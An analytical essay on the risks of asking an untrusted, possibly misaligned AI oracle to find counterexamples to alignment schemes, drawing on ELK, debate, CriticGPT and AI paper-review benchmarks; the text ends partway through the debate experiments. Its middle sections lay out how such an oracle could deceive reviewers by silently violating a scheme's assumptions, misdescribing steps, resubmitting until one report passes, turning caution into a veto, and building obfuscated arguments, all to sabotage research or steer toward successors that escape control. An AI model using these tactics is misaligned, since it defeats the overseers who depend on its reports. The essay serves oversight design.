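# How an untrusted AI oracle can fabricate, obscure or withhold counterexamples to alignment schemes

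## What an alignment counterexample is, and why ask an untrusted oracle for one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. An alignment scheme is a method for training or supervising an AI, together with the assumptions under which the method should work. An alignment counterexample is a described situation in which those assumptions hold and the resulting AI still behaves badly. Looking for counterexamples is slow, skilled work that a capable AI could in principle take over. But if that AI is itself misaligned, it may mislead people through what it reports or by not reporting a counterexample.

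An oracle is an AI system that people use only to answer questions and that cannot act on the world directly. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle can still cause harm because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a perfectly sealed system and finds that a skilled enough oracle could still trick or persuade its users into giving it more control. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle might help researchers with hard problems in designing safe agents, but might also do harm by manipulating its user. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses a more recent proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a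 question-answering system without goals of its own, and repeats the 2012 warning that isolating a misaligned oracle adds little safety.

An untrusted oracle is one that may be misaligned. Even if nobody has caught it lying, its users cannot rule out bad motives, so they can rely on its answers only as far as people can check them.

### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the search for counterexamples as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what a well-behaved AI would do in that world, and the breaker describes a badly behaved AI that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then challenge the counterexample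 by asking for more detail, looking for inconsistencies, or arguing that training would produce the well-behaved AI after all. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

In their first round, an AI runs the many locks and devices of a vault that holds a diamond. It considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human evaluators. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect.

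The prediction model has to represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the video. So the builder proposes adding a second output to the model, a "reporter", which uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can't supply reliable answers for the complicated cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, where they are confident about what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

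The breaker now describes a case in which the prediction model uses a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, and people reason with a different one. Two reporters then fit the training data. The "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" computes what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. On the easy cases a person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If the people who labelled the data made mistakes, the simulator would score better, because it copies the mistakes. Later the vault AI finds a plan that fools the camera. A person watching would believe that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator reports that it is.

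Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the alternative, and that this uncertainty is enough to count against the strategy.

The later rounds of the game matter because the breaker's stories grow more demanding. The builder has the person who operates the vault label the data, since operators know their own tricks. The breaker replies with a reporter that makes the best inferences possible from a human understanding of the world. It catches every trick a person could devise but misses an attack that relies on physics no person knows. The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker replies that ordinary machine learning may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process humans can follow, so the teaching would take much more than the original AI did. This reply is a conjecture about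 the relative resources needed for two kinds of learning, and it is much harder to assess than the story about the two reporters.

### What a counterexample has to contain

A counterexample bundles several claims together, and they can fail separately. In the vault case they are these:

1. The situation. A prediction model reasons with one Bayes net, people reason with another, and the vault AI eventually finds a plan that fools the camera.
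2. The claim that the scheme's assumptions hold. People labelled the easy cases correctly, and the reporter learned to answer them perfectly.
3. The argument that the AI then behaves badly. The human simulator passes training as well as the direct translator does, and it gives a false answer once the camera lies.
4. The claim that the case is plausible enough to matter. A real system might reason in roughly this way, and training might settle on the simulator.

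Christiano and colleagues count behaviour as bad only if the breaker can argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but if the thief replaces it atom by atom over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond ever left.

Their bar for plausibility is lower. They want strategies that work in the worst case, so a story counts if it is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely, and they say they accept "weird" counterexamples. They still exclude some cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". Such a reporter would also fit the training data, but they think the usual techniques for keeping a model simple would deal with it.

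Abram Demski points out in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game also works for schemes that promise only a high probability of success, where a builder can ignore a case if it is unlikely enough. In Demski's example, a builder's argument relies on at least one coin landing heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins that happens about once in a thousand throws, which could be too often for a plan that must not fail. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore the objection. An improbable case can still matter if it suggests many others like it, since together they may be too probable to dismiss.

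Demski also asks the breaker both to find holes in an argument whose assumptions hold and to show that an assumption is less plausible than it looked. These two jobs overlap. The builder in the vault case could add the assumption that training never produces a human simulator. The counterexample would then no longer satisfy the scheme's assumptions, and the scheme would formally count as safe. But people would still disagree about whether to rely on a scheme that needs such an assumption, which is again a question of plausibility. I know of no definition of a counterexample that avoids this question.

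TurnTrout, a commenter on the essay, objects that people who play this game tend to treat speculative dangers as settled. For example, they hear that an AI trained by reward might learn to model and exploit the reward process, conclude that simple reward training is hopeless, and design something contorted instead of asking when the danger arises and running experiments to find out. Demski replies that the builder is free to ask that question and run those experiments, but grants that TurnTrout may have spotted a real bias toward treating counterexamples as conclusive. This bias matters a good deal if the counterexamples come from an oracle with an incentive to get a scheme dropped.

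Honest experts also find it hard to judge whether a counterexample is plausible. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault example, offered prizes for new training strategies and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* sorts most of them by the counterexample that defeats them, and the counterexamples vary in quality. One family of proposals rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task. A dishonest reporter could defeat the simple versions by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words. The judges thought a reporter could essentially always do this, and gave such proposals only an honourable mention. Better versions prevented it, so the reporter would have to hide its message in details of the world that the camera doesn't reveal, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The judges called this a substantive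 further pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to those versions. They offered a counterexample to another family but weren't sure it was computationally feasible, and they acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls.

### Why the request is attractive

A scheme makes a general claim. If $A(s)$ means that the scheme's assumptions hold in situation $s$, and $G(s)$ means that the resulting AI behaves well there, then a sound scheme is one for which

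$$\text{for every } s:\quad A(s) \Rightarrow G(s).$$

A single situation $s$ with $A(s)$ true and $G(s)$ false refutes the claim. The researchers can check the situation themselves, so they don't need to trust whoever found it, just as a mathematician can check a factor of a supposedly prime number without trusting the person who supplied it.

Checking a counterexample also seems easier than finding one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare two levels of difficulty in supervising an AI with two classes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains problems for which it can quickly check a solution once someone supplies a "witness", evidence such as the factor in the example above. For an alignment counterexample, the witness is concrete evidence that lets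 a checker confirm the flaw within a set amount of time and effort. The human simulator came close to being such a witness, because it took insight to invent, but a reader can confirm in a few minutes that it gives the same answers as the honest reporter on the easy cases.

This would be a welcome exception in a field where checking is often the bottleneck. AI agents already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that develop training methods against known faults such as deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks can measure whether those faults shrink. The same paper names eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the vault, as a task that is hard to supervise. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar distinction and is more optimistic about work that people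 can evaluate by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual work. Asking for counterexamples seems to turn conceptual work into something people can evaluate, because the oracle does the thinking and returns a case that they can inspect.

Some of the four parts cross it better than others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Whether two reporters agree on a data set is crisp. Whether the scheme's assumptions hold is crisp only if somebody wrote them down precisely, and most schemes exist as a page or two of English. Plausibility is almost entirely fuzzy. Christiano and colleagues raise this difficulty in a footnote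 to the round about the resources human science requires, where they wonder how a builder could ever catch a breaker who answered "no" whenever the builder asked if people could learn some fact by a particular method.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two designs for an oracle with no reason to lie, but neither is suited to finding counterexamples. In their "counterfactual" oracle, an automatic system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits for events to settle the question, and scores the answer. The oracle earns reward only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. But events don't settle whether a training scheme has a flaw, at least not safely, and an automatic scorer would need a test for flaws that researchers lack. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle may only choose from a short list of harmless answers, such as yes and no. If it answers that a scheme is flawed,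 it can't supply a witness, so researchers would have to take its word.

### What can go wrong

Although one bad situation refutes a scheme, no number of failed searches can prove it sound, because the next search might cover new situations. Christiano and colleagues accept this. They say their goal is a strategy for which they can't think of a counterexample despite trying hard, and they would consider such a strategy ready to start testing.

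Failed searches are still evidence, and an example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that a scheme has a 50% chance of being flawed, and that an honest oracle finds a real flaw 80% of the time when there is one and never reports a flaw that doesn't exist. The table shows the average results for 100 schemes.

| | The oracle reports a counterexample | The oracle reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
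| The scheme is sound | Honest oracle: 0 schemes. The report is false, and researchers who believe it drop a sound scheme. | Honest oracle: 50 schemes. The silence is accurate. |
| The scheme is flawed | Honest oracle: 40 schemes. The report is true, and researchers are right to drop or repair the scheme. | Honest oracle: 10 schemes. Researchers who take silence for clearance adopt a flawed scheme. |

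An honest oracle's reports are all correct, and when it reports no flaw, the chance that the scheme has one falls from one half to one in six (10 of the 60 silent cases). That figure holds only if the oracle tried to find a flaw. A misaligned oracle can invent flaws in the 50 sound schemes and keep quiet about the 40 flaws that an honest search would have found. It can also describe a false flaw in a scheme that has a real one. Researchers who then drop the scheme make the right choice by luck, but those who try to repair it will fix the wrong part.

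Two of the cells are harmful errors. Dropping a sound scheme wastes the work that went into it and leaves researchers with an alternative that may be worse. They can revisit the decision later if somebody thinks to look again. Adopting a flawed scheme may leave no such chance. Bowkis and colleagues stress that alignment lacks the safe feedback that other sciences use to correct their mistakes, since an over-optimistic assessment can lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices the error. I therefore think adopting a flawed scheme is the worse error in a single decision. Over many decisions the gap narrows, because an oracle that discredits every sound scheme leaves only flawed ones to choose from.

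An oracle might want either outcome if it has goals that its developers would not endorse. A sound scheme threatens those goals, because the developers could use it to retrain the oracle or to build successors that don't share them. A flawed scheme might produce a successor that shares the oracle's goals, or at least one that escapes human control. Bowkis and colleagues list this kind of research sabotage among the ways automated alignment could fail, then set it aside to argue that honest errors alone could be catastrophic. Their argument applies here too, because an oracle that isn't trying to mislead anyone can still report a nonexistent flaw or miss a real one, and the researchers would see the same output as they would from sabotage.

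If people can't check an oracle's claim unaided, they might set another AI against it. Irving and colleagues proposed this idea, called debate, as a way of training AI systems. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge, who may know much less than either of them, decides which one said the most useful true things. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. In theory, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far bigger. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed by revealing six of its pixels between them to an image classifier that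 acted as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The players could not lie about a pixel, so every dispute ended in something the judge could see directly. An argument about an alignment scheme may never reach such a point, and researchers studying debate later found long arguments containing an error that neither side could locate.

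## Fabricated counterexamples and the human check that should stop them

An oracle can get researchers to abandon a sound scheme by inventing a flaw in it. Human reviewers check the oracle's report for mistakes for as long as they can. If they find none, they accept the report, and the researchers drop the scheme or change it to fix a problem it never had. A false counterexample can also harm later work, because researchers reuse counterexamples, as the judges of the Alignment Research Center's prize did. It would then count against every new scheme of the same kind.

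### How a false report can look

A hypothetical scheme for the vault shows where a false report can go wrong. The researchers use any method they like to train a reporter to say whether the diamond is still in place. They then test the reporter on 10,000 of the vault AI's plans, chosen at random. After the AI carries out each plan, the reporter answers, and then inspectors open the vault and examine the diamond by hand. The researchers deploy the reporter only if it made no mistakes.

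The scheme assumes that inspectors can always tell whether they have the real diamond, and that the test plans are a random sample of the plans the vault AI will go on to use. It promises that a bad reporter is very unlikely to pass. A reporter that is wrong about a fraction $e$ of the plans passes with probability

$$(1-e)^{10{,}000},$$

which is about 1 in 22,000 if it is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and less if it is wrong more often. Ten thousand inspections are expensive, and a reporter with very rare errors could still pass. But the scheme does what it promises whenever its assumptions hold.

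An oracle that wants the scheme dropped could describe a failure that violates one of the scheme's assumptions, without saying so. It might report that the vault's owners fit new locks after the test, that the vault AI then finds new kinds of plans, and that the reporter, which was not trained on such plans, declares a stolen diamond safe. All of this could happen, but the scheme's guarantee doesn't cover it because the later plans no longer resemble the sample. Reviewers may miss this if the report stresses that the inspectors drew their sample at random, which was true at the time of the test. They may also miss it because the story rightly suggests that the researchers should repeat the test whenever the vault changes.

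The oracle could instead misdescribe the scheme. It might write that the inspectors judge the test plans by watching the camera video, in which case the human simulator would pass the test. The human simulator is a serious counterexample, but to a different scheme. Reviewers who know the literature will recognise the argument and correctly remember that it worked against that scheme. The only error is in half a sentence near the beginning, which misstates how the inspectors judge the plans.

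Or the report could contain a step that does not follow. Suppose it describes the scheme correctly and proposes as a counterexample a reporter that is wrong about one plan in 500. A single inspection would expose this reporter with a probability of only 0.2%, so the report concludes that the reporter would probably pass. But the scheme runs 10,000 inspections, and the chance of surviving all of them is about two in a billion. A reviewer can check this calculation in a minute. The same mistake in a forty-page derivation would take far longer to find, and some long arguments contain an error that nobody can find.

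Finally, the oracle could admit that the chance is two in a billion and describe a world in which the reporter passes anyway. Every step of that report would be true, but it would falsely suggest that the case should change someone's mind about the scheme. Such a case would count against a strategy meant to work in the worst case, whereas this scheme promises only a high probability of success. The oracle could make the suggestion more persuasive by adding details about the thief and the night of the theft, because a detailed story often feels more likely even though each added detail can only make it less likely.

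### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that reviewers wrongly accept only 5% of false reports. If an oracle submits $n$ independent false reports about the same scheme, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n.$$

This passes 50% at the fourteenth report and reaches 64% at the twentieth. An oracle that sent 20 false reports about each of the 50 sound schemes in the earlier example of 100 would get researchers to drop about 32 of them. To keep the risk per scheme at 5% over 20 reports, the reviewers could accept no more than about 0.26% of false reports, so they would have to be almost twenty times as strict.

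The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. If one review panel in twenty is careless and accepts everything, sending 20 reports to the same panel leaves the oracle's chance of success at 5%. But suppose every reviewer misjudges one kind of argument, and 5% of false reports use it. An oracle trying reports at random still has a 64% chance of submitting at least one such report within 20 attempts. Once it has seen which report was accepted, it can use the same kind of argument against every later scheme.

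A capable oracle could draft a thousand false reports, predict which one the reviewers would find most convincing, and submit only that one. The researchers could not then use the 5% success rate they measured on ordinary false reports to estimate that report's chance of fooling the reviewers.

Limiting the number of reports per scheme helps against the first of these methods. Keeping a record of rejected reports also helps, because people who know that nineteen reports were false should be wary of a persuasive twentieth. Neither measure helps much against an oracle that privately selects which reports to submit.

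### How caution gives the oracle a veto

Reviewers will often be unable to decide whether a report is right. Since adopting a flawed scheme may be the worse error, it seems prudent to reject a scheme whenever a report leaves them in serious doubt. But this rule lets the oracle get a sound scheme rejected by writing a false report that the reviewers can neither confirm nor refute. If each false report has a 30% chance of leaving them in serious doubt, the chance that they reject a sound scheme is 83% after five independent reports and 99.9% after 20.

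The rule of rejecting doubtful schemes can also lead researchers to adopt a flawed one. Suppose they will adopt whichever scheme survives review. The oracle raises doubts about every sound scheme and says nothing against a flawed one that suits its goals. Each rejection looks careful, but the researchers end up with the flawed scheme. The rule protects people only if most of the doubts are about flawed schemes, and here the oracle chooses which schemes to raise doubts about.

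Ignoring every unsettled report would be no better, because real counterexamples can be hard to check too. Researchers could instead give people a fixed amount of time to investigate an unsettled report and decide beforehand what to do if it remains unsettled. An oracle could still waste a lot of their time, but an unsettled report would no longer automatically block a scheme. The researchers should also ask whether the alternative scheme could survive equally hostile reports, since rejecting a scheme is only cautious if the alternative is safer.

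### False flaws from models that are not trying to deceive

How much suspicion a false report deserves depends on how often honest models make false reports. Some early evidence comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in programs written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code so that the people rating the critiques knew at least one real fault to look for.

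On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. But it invented bugs as well, and longer critiques tended to include more of both real and false bugs, so McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that let them choose a balance between the two.

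McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors the model's critique as a starting point. The contractors often deleted some of its comments, and these human-model teams caught about as many bugs as models working alone while reporting fewer invented ones. So people can filter out some false reports, at least where they can run the code. But raters agreed with each other less when they had no known bug as a reference, and the paper notes that contractors may struggle to check critiques that make obscure claims. Reviewers of a sound alignment scheme never have a known flaw to compare a report with, because the scheme has no real flaw.

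More recent measurements cover AI systems that review scientific papers. This task is closer to reviewing an alignment scheme, because the reviewer criticises an argument or the design of an experiment, and often nobody can check the criticism by running a program. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applied five such systems to 600 papers from the conferences ICML 2025, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted every criticism, compared it with the paper and discarded those it considered invalid. It classed about 3.6% of the flaws reported by Reviewer2 as invented, and about 16.2% of those reported by CycleReviewer. Reviewer2 also found 64% of the critical flaws on a list pooled from human and AI reviews, while human reviewers found 31%.

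Phan and colleagues report that all the invented flaws were minor and that no system fabricated a fatal problem with a paper's method. The evidence for this is weak, because any false critical flaw that the judging model accepted would have been listed as real. The finding would be reassuring if it held for alignment, where a false counterexample always alleges a fatal problem. Fifteen senior researchers re-examined the criticisms of 25 papers and agreed with the model about which were valid 78% of the time. The disagreement rate of about 22% is higher than either of the invention rates based on the model's judgments.

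In the same benchmark, human reviewers found significantly more critical flaws in papers that the conferences later rejected than in those they accepted, but none of the five AI systems did. If an oracle is equally likely to report a flaw whether or not the scheme has one, the fact that it reported a flaw is no evidence that one exists, so reviewers have to judge the report entirely on its content.

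Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, used 3,900 papers with human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so when authors or other reviewers had disputed an opinion, they used the conference's summary of the reviews to decide who was right, and removed the opinion if it was judged wrong. On a third of the papers, a language model then scored AI reviewers' comments from 1 to 5 for agreement with the remaining human opinions. Human reviewers, scored the same way, got 3.55. GPT-5.2 got 3.91, and the 18 models averaged 3.46.

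These scores measure agreement with people, so a model can do well by repeating a common human mistake. One finding does not depend on that agreement. Every model occasionally criticised a paper's figures, fewer than five times per hundred papers, and those criticisms can only have been guesses because the models received only the text.

The human reviews also contained many apparent errors. In 76% of the papers, authors had objected to at least one opinion that the procedure then marked as wrong, mostly because a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or missed a detail. The true figure is uncertain, because PhD students who checked the procedure on 50 papers agreed with its decisions in disputes between reviewers and authors only 67% of the time, and only 50% of the time for rejected papers. Still, people who miss details in a paper under review could easily miss that an oracle has misdescribed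 one step of a scheme.

All of this evidence comes from models that make mistakes without intending to deceive. A false report therefore doesn't prove bad intent, and a deceptive oracle that is caught can claim it made a mistake. The evidence doesn't show how often such an oracle would succeed, since it might report far fewer false flaws than CycleReviewer and prepare each one carefully for a scheme that matters. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records on scientific publishing, warns that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers are, because authors who can observe a reviewer learn to write for it. An oracle that sees which of its reports people accept can learn to write for them in the same way. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety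 Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested people against deliberate deception. Human auditors scored 0.59 at separating sabotaged from honest research, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was not significantly better than chance.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The hope that human reviewers can stop false reports is part of a wider dispute about using AI for alignment research. Jan Leike (2022), in *alignment mvp*, proposed building an AI aligned just well enough to help align more capable ones. Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is often easier than generation. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. He added that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals even with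 AI assistance, they won't adopt good proposals from humans either.

A commenter on the post objected that if people select the proposals that look best to a human reviewer, they also select the ones that fool the reviewer, so the top-rated of a million ideas might only be the most persuasive. The reply was that this depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good result is much easier than producing one, and alignment seemed to lie somewhere between these fields and those where everything depends on complicated judgements. The commenter answered that judging is easy in the first three fields because they define what they study precisely, and that alignment lacks such definitions for many of its central concepts.

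Another commenter thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography. A defender of Leike's view replied that recognising an attack on a cipher is plainly easier than inventing one. The critic then asked how much work it had taken to learn which attacks to look for, and guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher that nobody has yet proved secure, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to judge ciphers.

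This exchange applies better to counterexamples than to whole proposals, because a successful attack on a cipher is a counterexample to the claim that the cipher is safe. The defender seems right that such attacks are easier to check than to find, but someone who breaks a cipher can usually prove it by decrypting a secret message. An alignment counterexample rarely comes with such conclusive proof, and without it reviewers have to judge an informal argument. The critic's point about effort also applies, because researchers have had only a few years to learn to recognize bad counterexamples.

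A commenter made a further objection using made-up numbers. Suppose that $2^{200}$ texts of a certain length look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and only $2^{100}$ of these are correct. A text picked at random from the persuasive ones is then correct with a probability of $2^{-100}$. Longer study would expose more of the bad ones, but the commenter guessed that about $2^{150}$ persuasive texts might survive five years of an expert's thought, and almost all of these would still be wrong.

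An obvious objection is that the same count would also be a reason to reject proposals written by people. Defenders of the argument replied that people don't pick at random from everything persuasive. Most people are trying to be right, and nobody selected their honest mistakes for looking convincing. A reader of a human proposal therefore relies partly on the author's good faith. This seems to be the most important point for an untrusted oracle, because researchers can't assume that it acts in good faith. The count matters less, since a deceptive oracle doesn't draw reports at random and needs only one false report that its reviewers will believe.

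In the discussion, Leike took a more modest position than his slogan suggests. He thought it was probably false that people could avoid ever accepting a bad proposal, but he was optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them. He also observed that missing some good proposals doesn't matter much, because more computing power can generate others. Using more computing power to search for counterexamples may turn up real flaws that a shorter search missed, but it also gives false reports more chances to get past the reviewers.

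Later writing has not settled the matter. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adopts Leike's goal and his name for it, but begins its survey of possible failures with problems of evaluation, and finds that these arise even with AIs that are not working against people. Researchers who feel good at judging papers may also be overconfident, because they may be remembering bad papers that they rightly dismissed. Recognising poor work doesn't show that they could tell an excellent fake from the real thing.

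### Requiring a witness

Reviewers might do better to ask for a witness they can check than to judge a report as a whole. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* for a related problem, how to test AI systems on questions that people can no longer answer or grade. In their method, models criticise one another's answers, and a person only has to check the specific error a critic alleges. Someone who cannot judge a fifty-page proof may still be able to check in a few minutes whether line 12 follows from line 11.

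They define a critique as a claim $c$ together with a witness $w$. A verifier $V$ with budget $B$ examines the witness against the question $q$ and the answer $a$, and reaches one of three verdicts:

$$\mathrm{Check}_V(w;q,a,B)\in\{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}.$$

The critique is valid only if the verdict is "upheld". Critics may make three kinds of claim. An incorrectness claim is that the answer contains a specific error, and its witness might be a counterexample or an internal contradiction. An ill-posedness claim is that the question is defective, for instance because two incompatible readings lead to different answers. An obscurity claim is that the answer leaves out steps or definitions that a verifier would need to check it.

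Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematical questions with eight language models, which wrote questions for each other, answered them and criticised them. A panel of other models judged each disputed critique, and people decided when the panel was not unanimous. The resulting rankings changed little when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated well with scores on human-made benchmarks. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models took over the human role, which suggests that a judge can be useful while knowing much less than the models it judges. We can't infer from this how often a judge upheld a false critique, since a fair number of mistakes can leave a ranking unchanged if they are spread evenly over the models.

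The method's guarantee is deliberately one-sided. An upheld witness shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain an error that no critic found. An upheld witness is conclusive only because the definition requires verifiers never to uphold an invalid one, and real reviewers will sometimes do so. A good witness can make this rarer by replacing a judgement about a long argument with a small, definite check. If reviewers wrongly uphold one false witness in a thousand instead of one false report in twenty, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds falls from 64% to about 2%.

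Researchers need to change two features of the method before using it on alignment schemes. First, Marro and colleagues drop any episode that ends without a verdict, which does little harm to a benchmark with many other questions. Researchers choosing an alignment scheme still have to make a decision, so they need a rule for unresolved reports that doesn't let the oracle veto a scheme. Second, an upheld obscurity claim defeats the answer in the benchmark. Most alignment schemes are so short and informal that an oracle could truthfully find missing definitions in them, so researchers should treat such a claim as a request for a clearer description and keep considering the scheme.

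### Which parts of a counterexample have a witness

The claims bundled into an alignment counterexample differ a good deal in what a reviewer can check.

| Claim in the report | Evidence that a reviewer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme works as the report describes | The matching passage from the scheme's own text | Little, if the text is precise |
| The scheme's assumptions hold | For each assumption, the fact in the story that satisfies it | Whether a loosely worded assumption covers the case, and what the story leaves out |
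| The AI then behaves badly | A calculation, a proof step, or a small trained model that passes the test and later gives a wrong answer | Whether a large system would behave like the small one |
| The case is likely enough to matter | A probability calculated from numbers that everyone accepts | Almost everything else |

A human checker can refute the report about the camera by quoting the passage in the scheme's text where inspectors open the vault, because the human simulator argument then doesn't apply. The checker can refute the claim about 10,000 inspections by doing the sum.

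The story about the new locks is harder to expose because it leaves a fact out. A reviewer has to notice that one assumption has failed, while the oracle can describe at length how the others hold. The researchers can shift this work to the oracle by requiring it to list every assumption with the fact that satisfies it. The oracle would then have to state openly that plans that depend on the new locks resemble plans from before the locks existed, a falsehood that a single reviewer or a second model could point out.

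Experiments can sometimes test whether the AI would behave badly. Researchers could train a small reporter on a simulated vault and see if it passes the test and then fails. They would have to write or check the simulation themselves, since one from the oracle might have the failure built in. A positive result would show that the failure can happen in a small model, but not that it happens in a much larger one. Much of the disagreement about alignment schemes is over whether small-scale results carry over to larger models.

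A witness can show that a counterexample is plausible only in unusual cases, such as the reporter that passes by luck, where anyone can calculate the odds. Marro and colleagues say that their approach fits poorly where evaluation is subjective, or where someone claims that something exists without constructing it. Many alignment counterexamples have both features. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, conjectured about how efficiently machine learning can acquire knowledge but offered no example that a reader could check. They may well be right, but a deceptive oracle could use the same kind of conjecture to argue against any scheme.

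If researchers accepted only reports with a witness for every part, they would lose some of the best counterexamples they have. Even the human simulator would fail this rule, because nobody can quickly confirm that training would produce it. It makes more sense to base the response to a report on its evidence. A report with a witness for every part can be enough to drop a scheme, whoever wrote it. If only the plausibility of the case lacks a witness, researchers can try to test it, or ask people who had no contact with the oracle how likely they find it. A report without any witness deserves about as much weight as an anonymous suggestion. It may be worth looking into, but the scheme stays under consideration in the meantime.

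## Obfuscated arguments: errors that neither side can locate

An oracle can support every step of a false report and still make the report impossible to check, because it can use more steps than people have time to examine. Asking a second, equally capable AI to find the false step fails if the report is an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain an error that neither its author nor an equally able opponent can locate. Both AIs know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

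*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a milder tactic, in which a dishonest debater makes plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. More time would solve this, because the honest debater knows what is wrong with the claims. More time helps against an obfuscated argument only if there is enough to check nearly every step.

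### The physics debates

The main evidence that people can build such arguments comes from experiments at OpenAI with humans in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first round, from 2019. The team reasoned that if a set of rules can't get physics experts to give a layperson correct answers, it probably won't work on an AI that knows more than its supervisors. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question and another a wrong one. A judge who knew less physics than either debater had ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

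Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require conceptual understanding but little calculation. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points.

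The team therefore structured the debates. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims and could object to the other's claims. Each later round covered only one disputed claim from the round before, until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle. Another rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later rounds, so that the opponent couldn't change the meaning of a word halfway through. Human teammates stood in for the copies. The team accepted as judges only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

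These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity, but not when the honest debater couldn't tell which claim to dispute. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the other side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure differed between the pipes, so one squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

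The judge could have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because a judge has to understand the subject to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and they wanted a method that would also work when the judge doesn't understand it.

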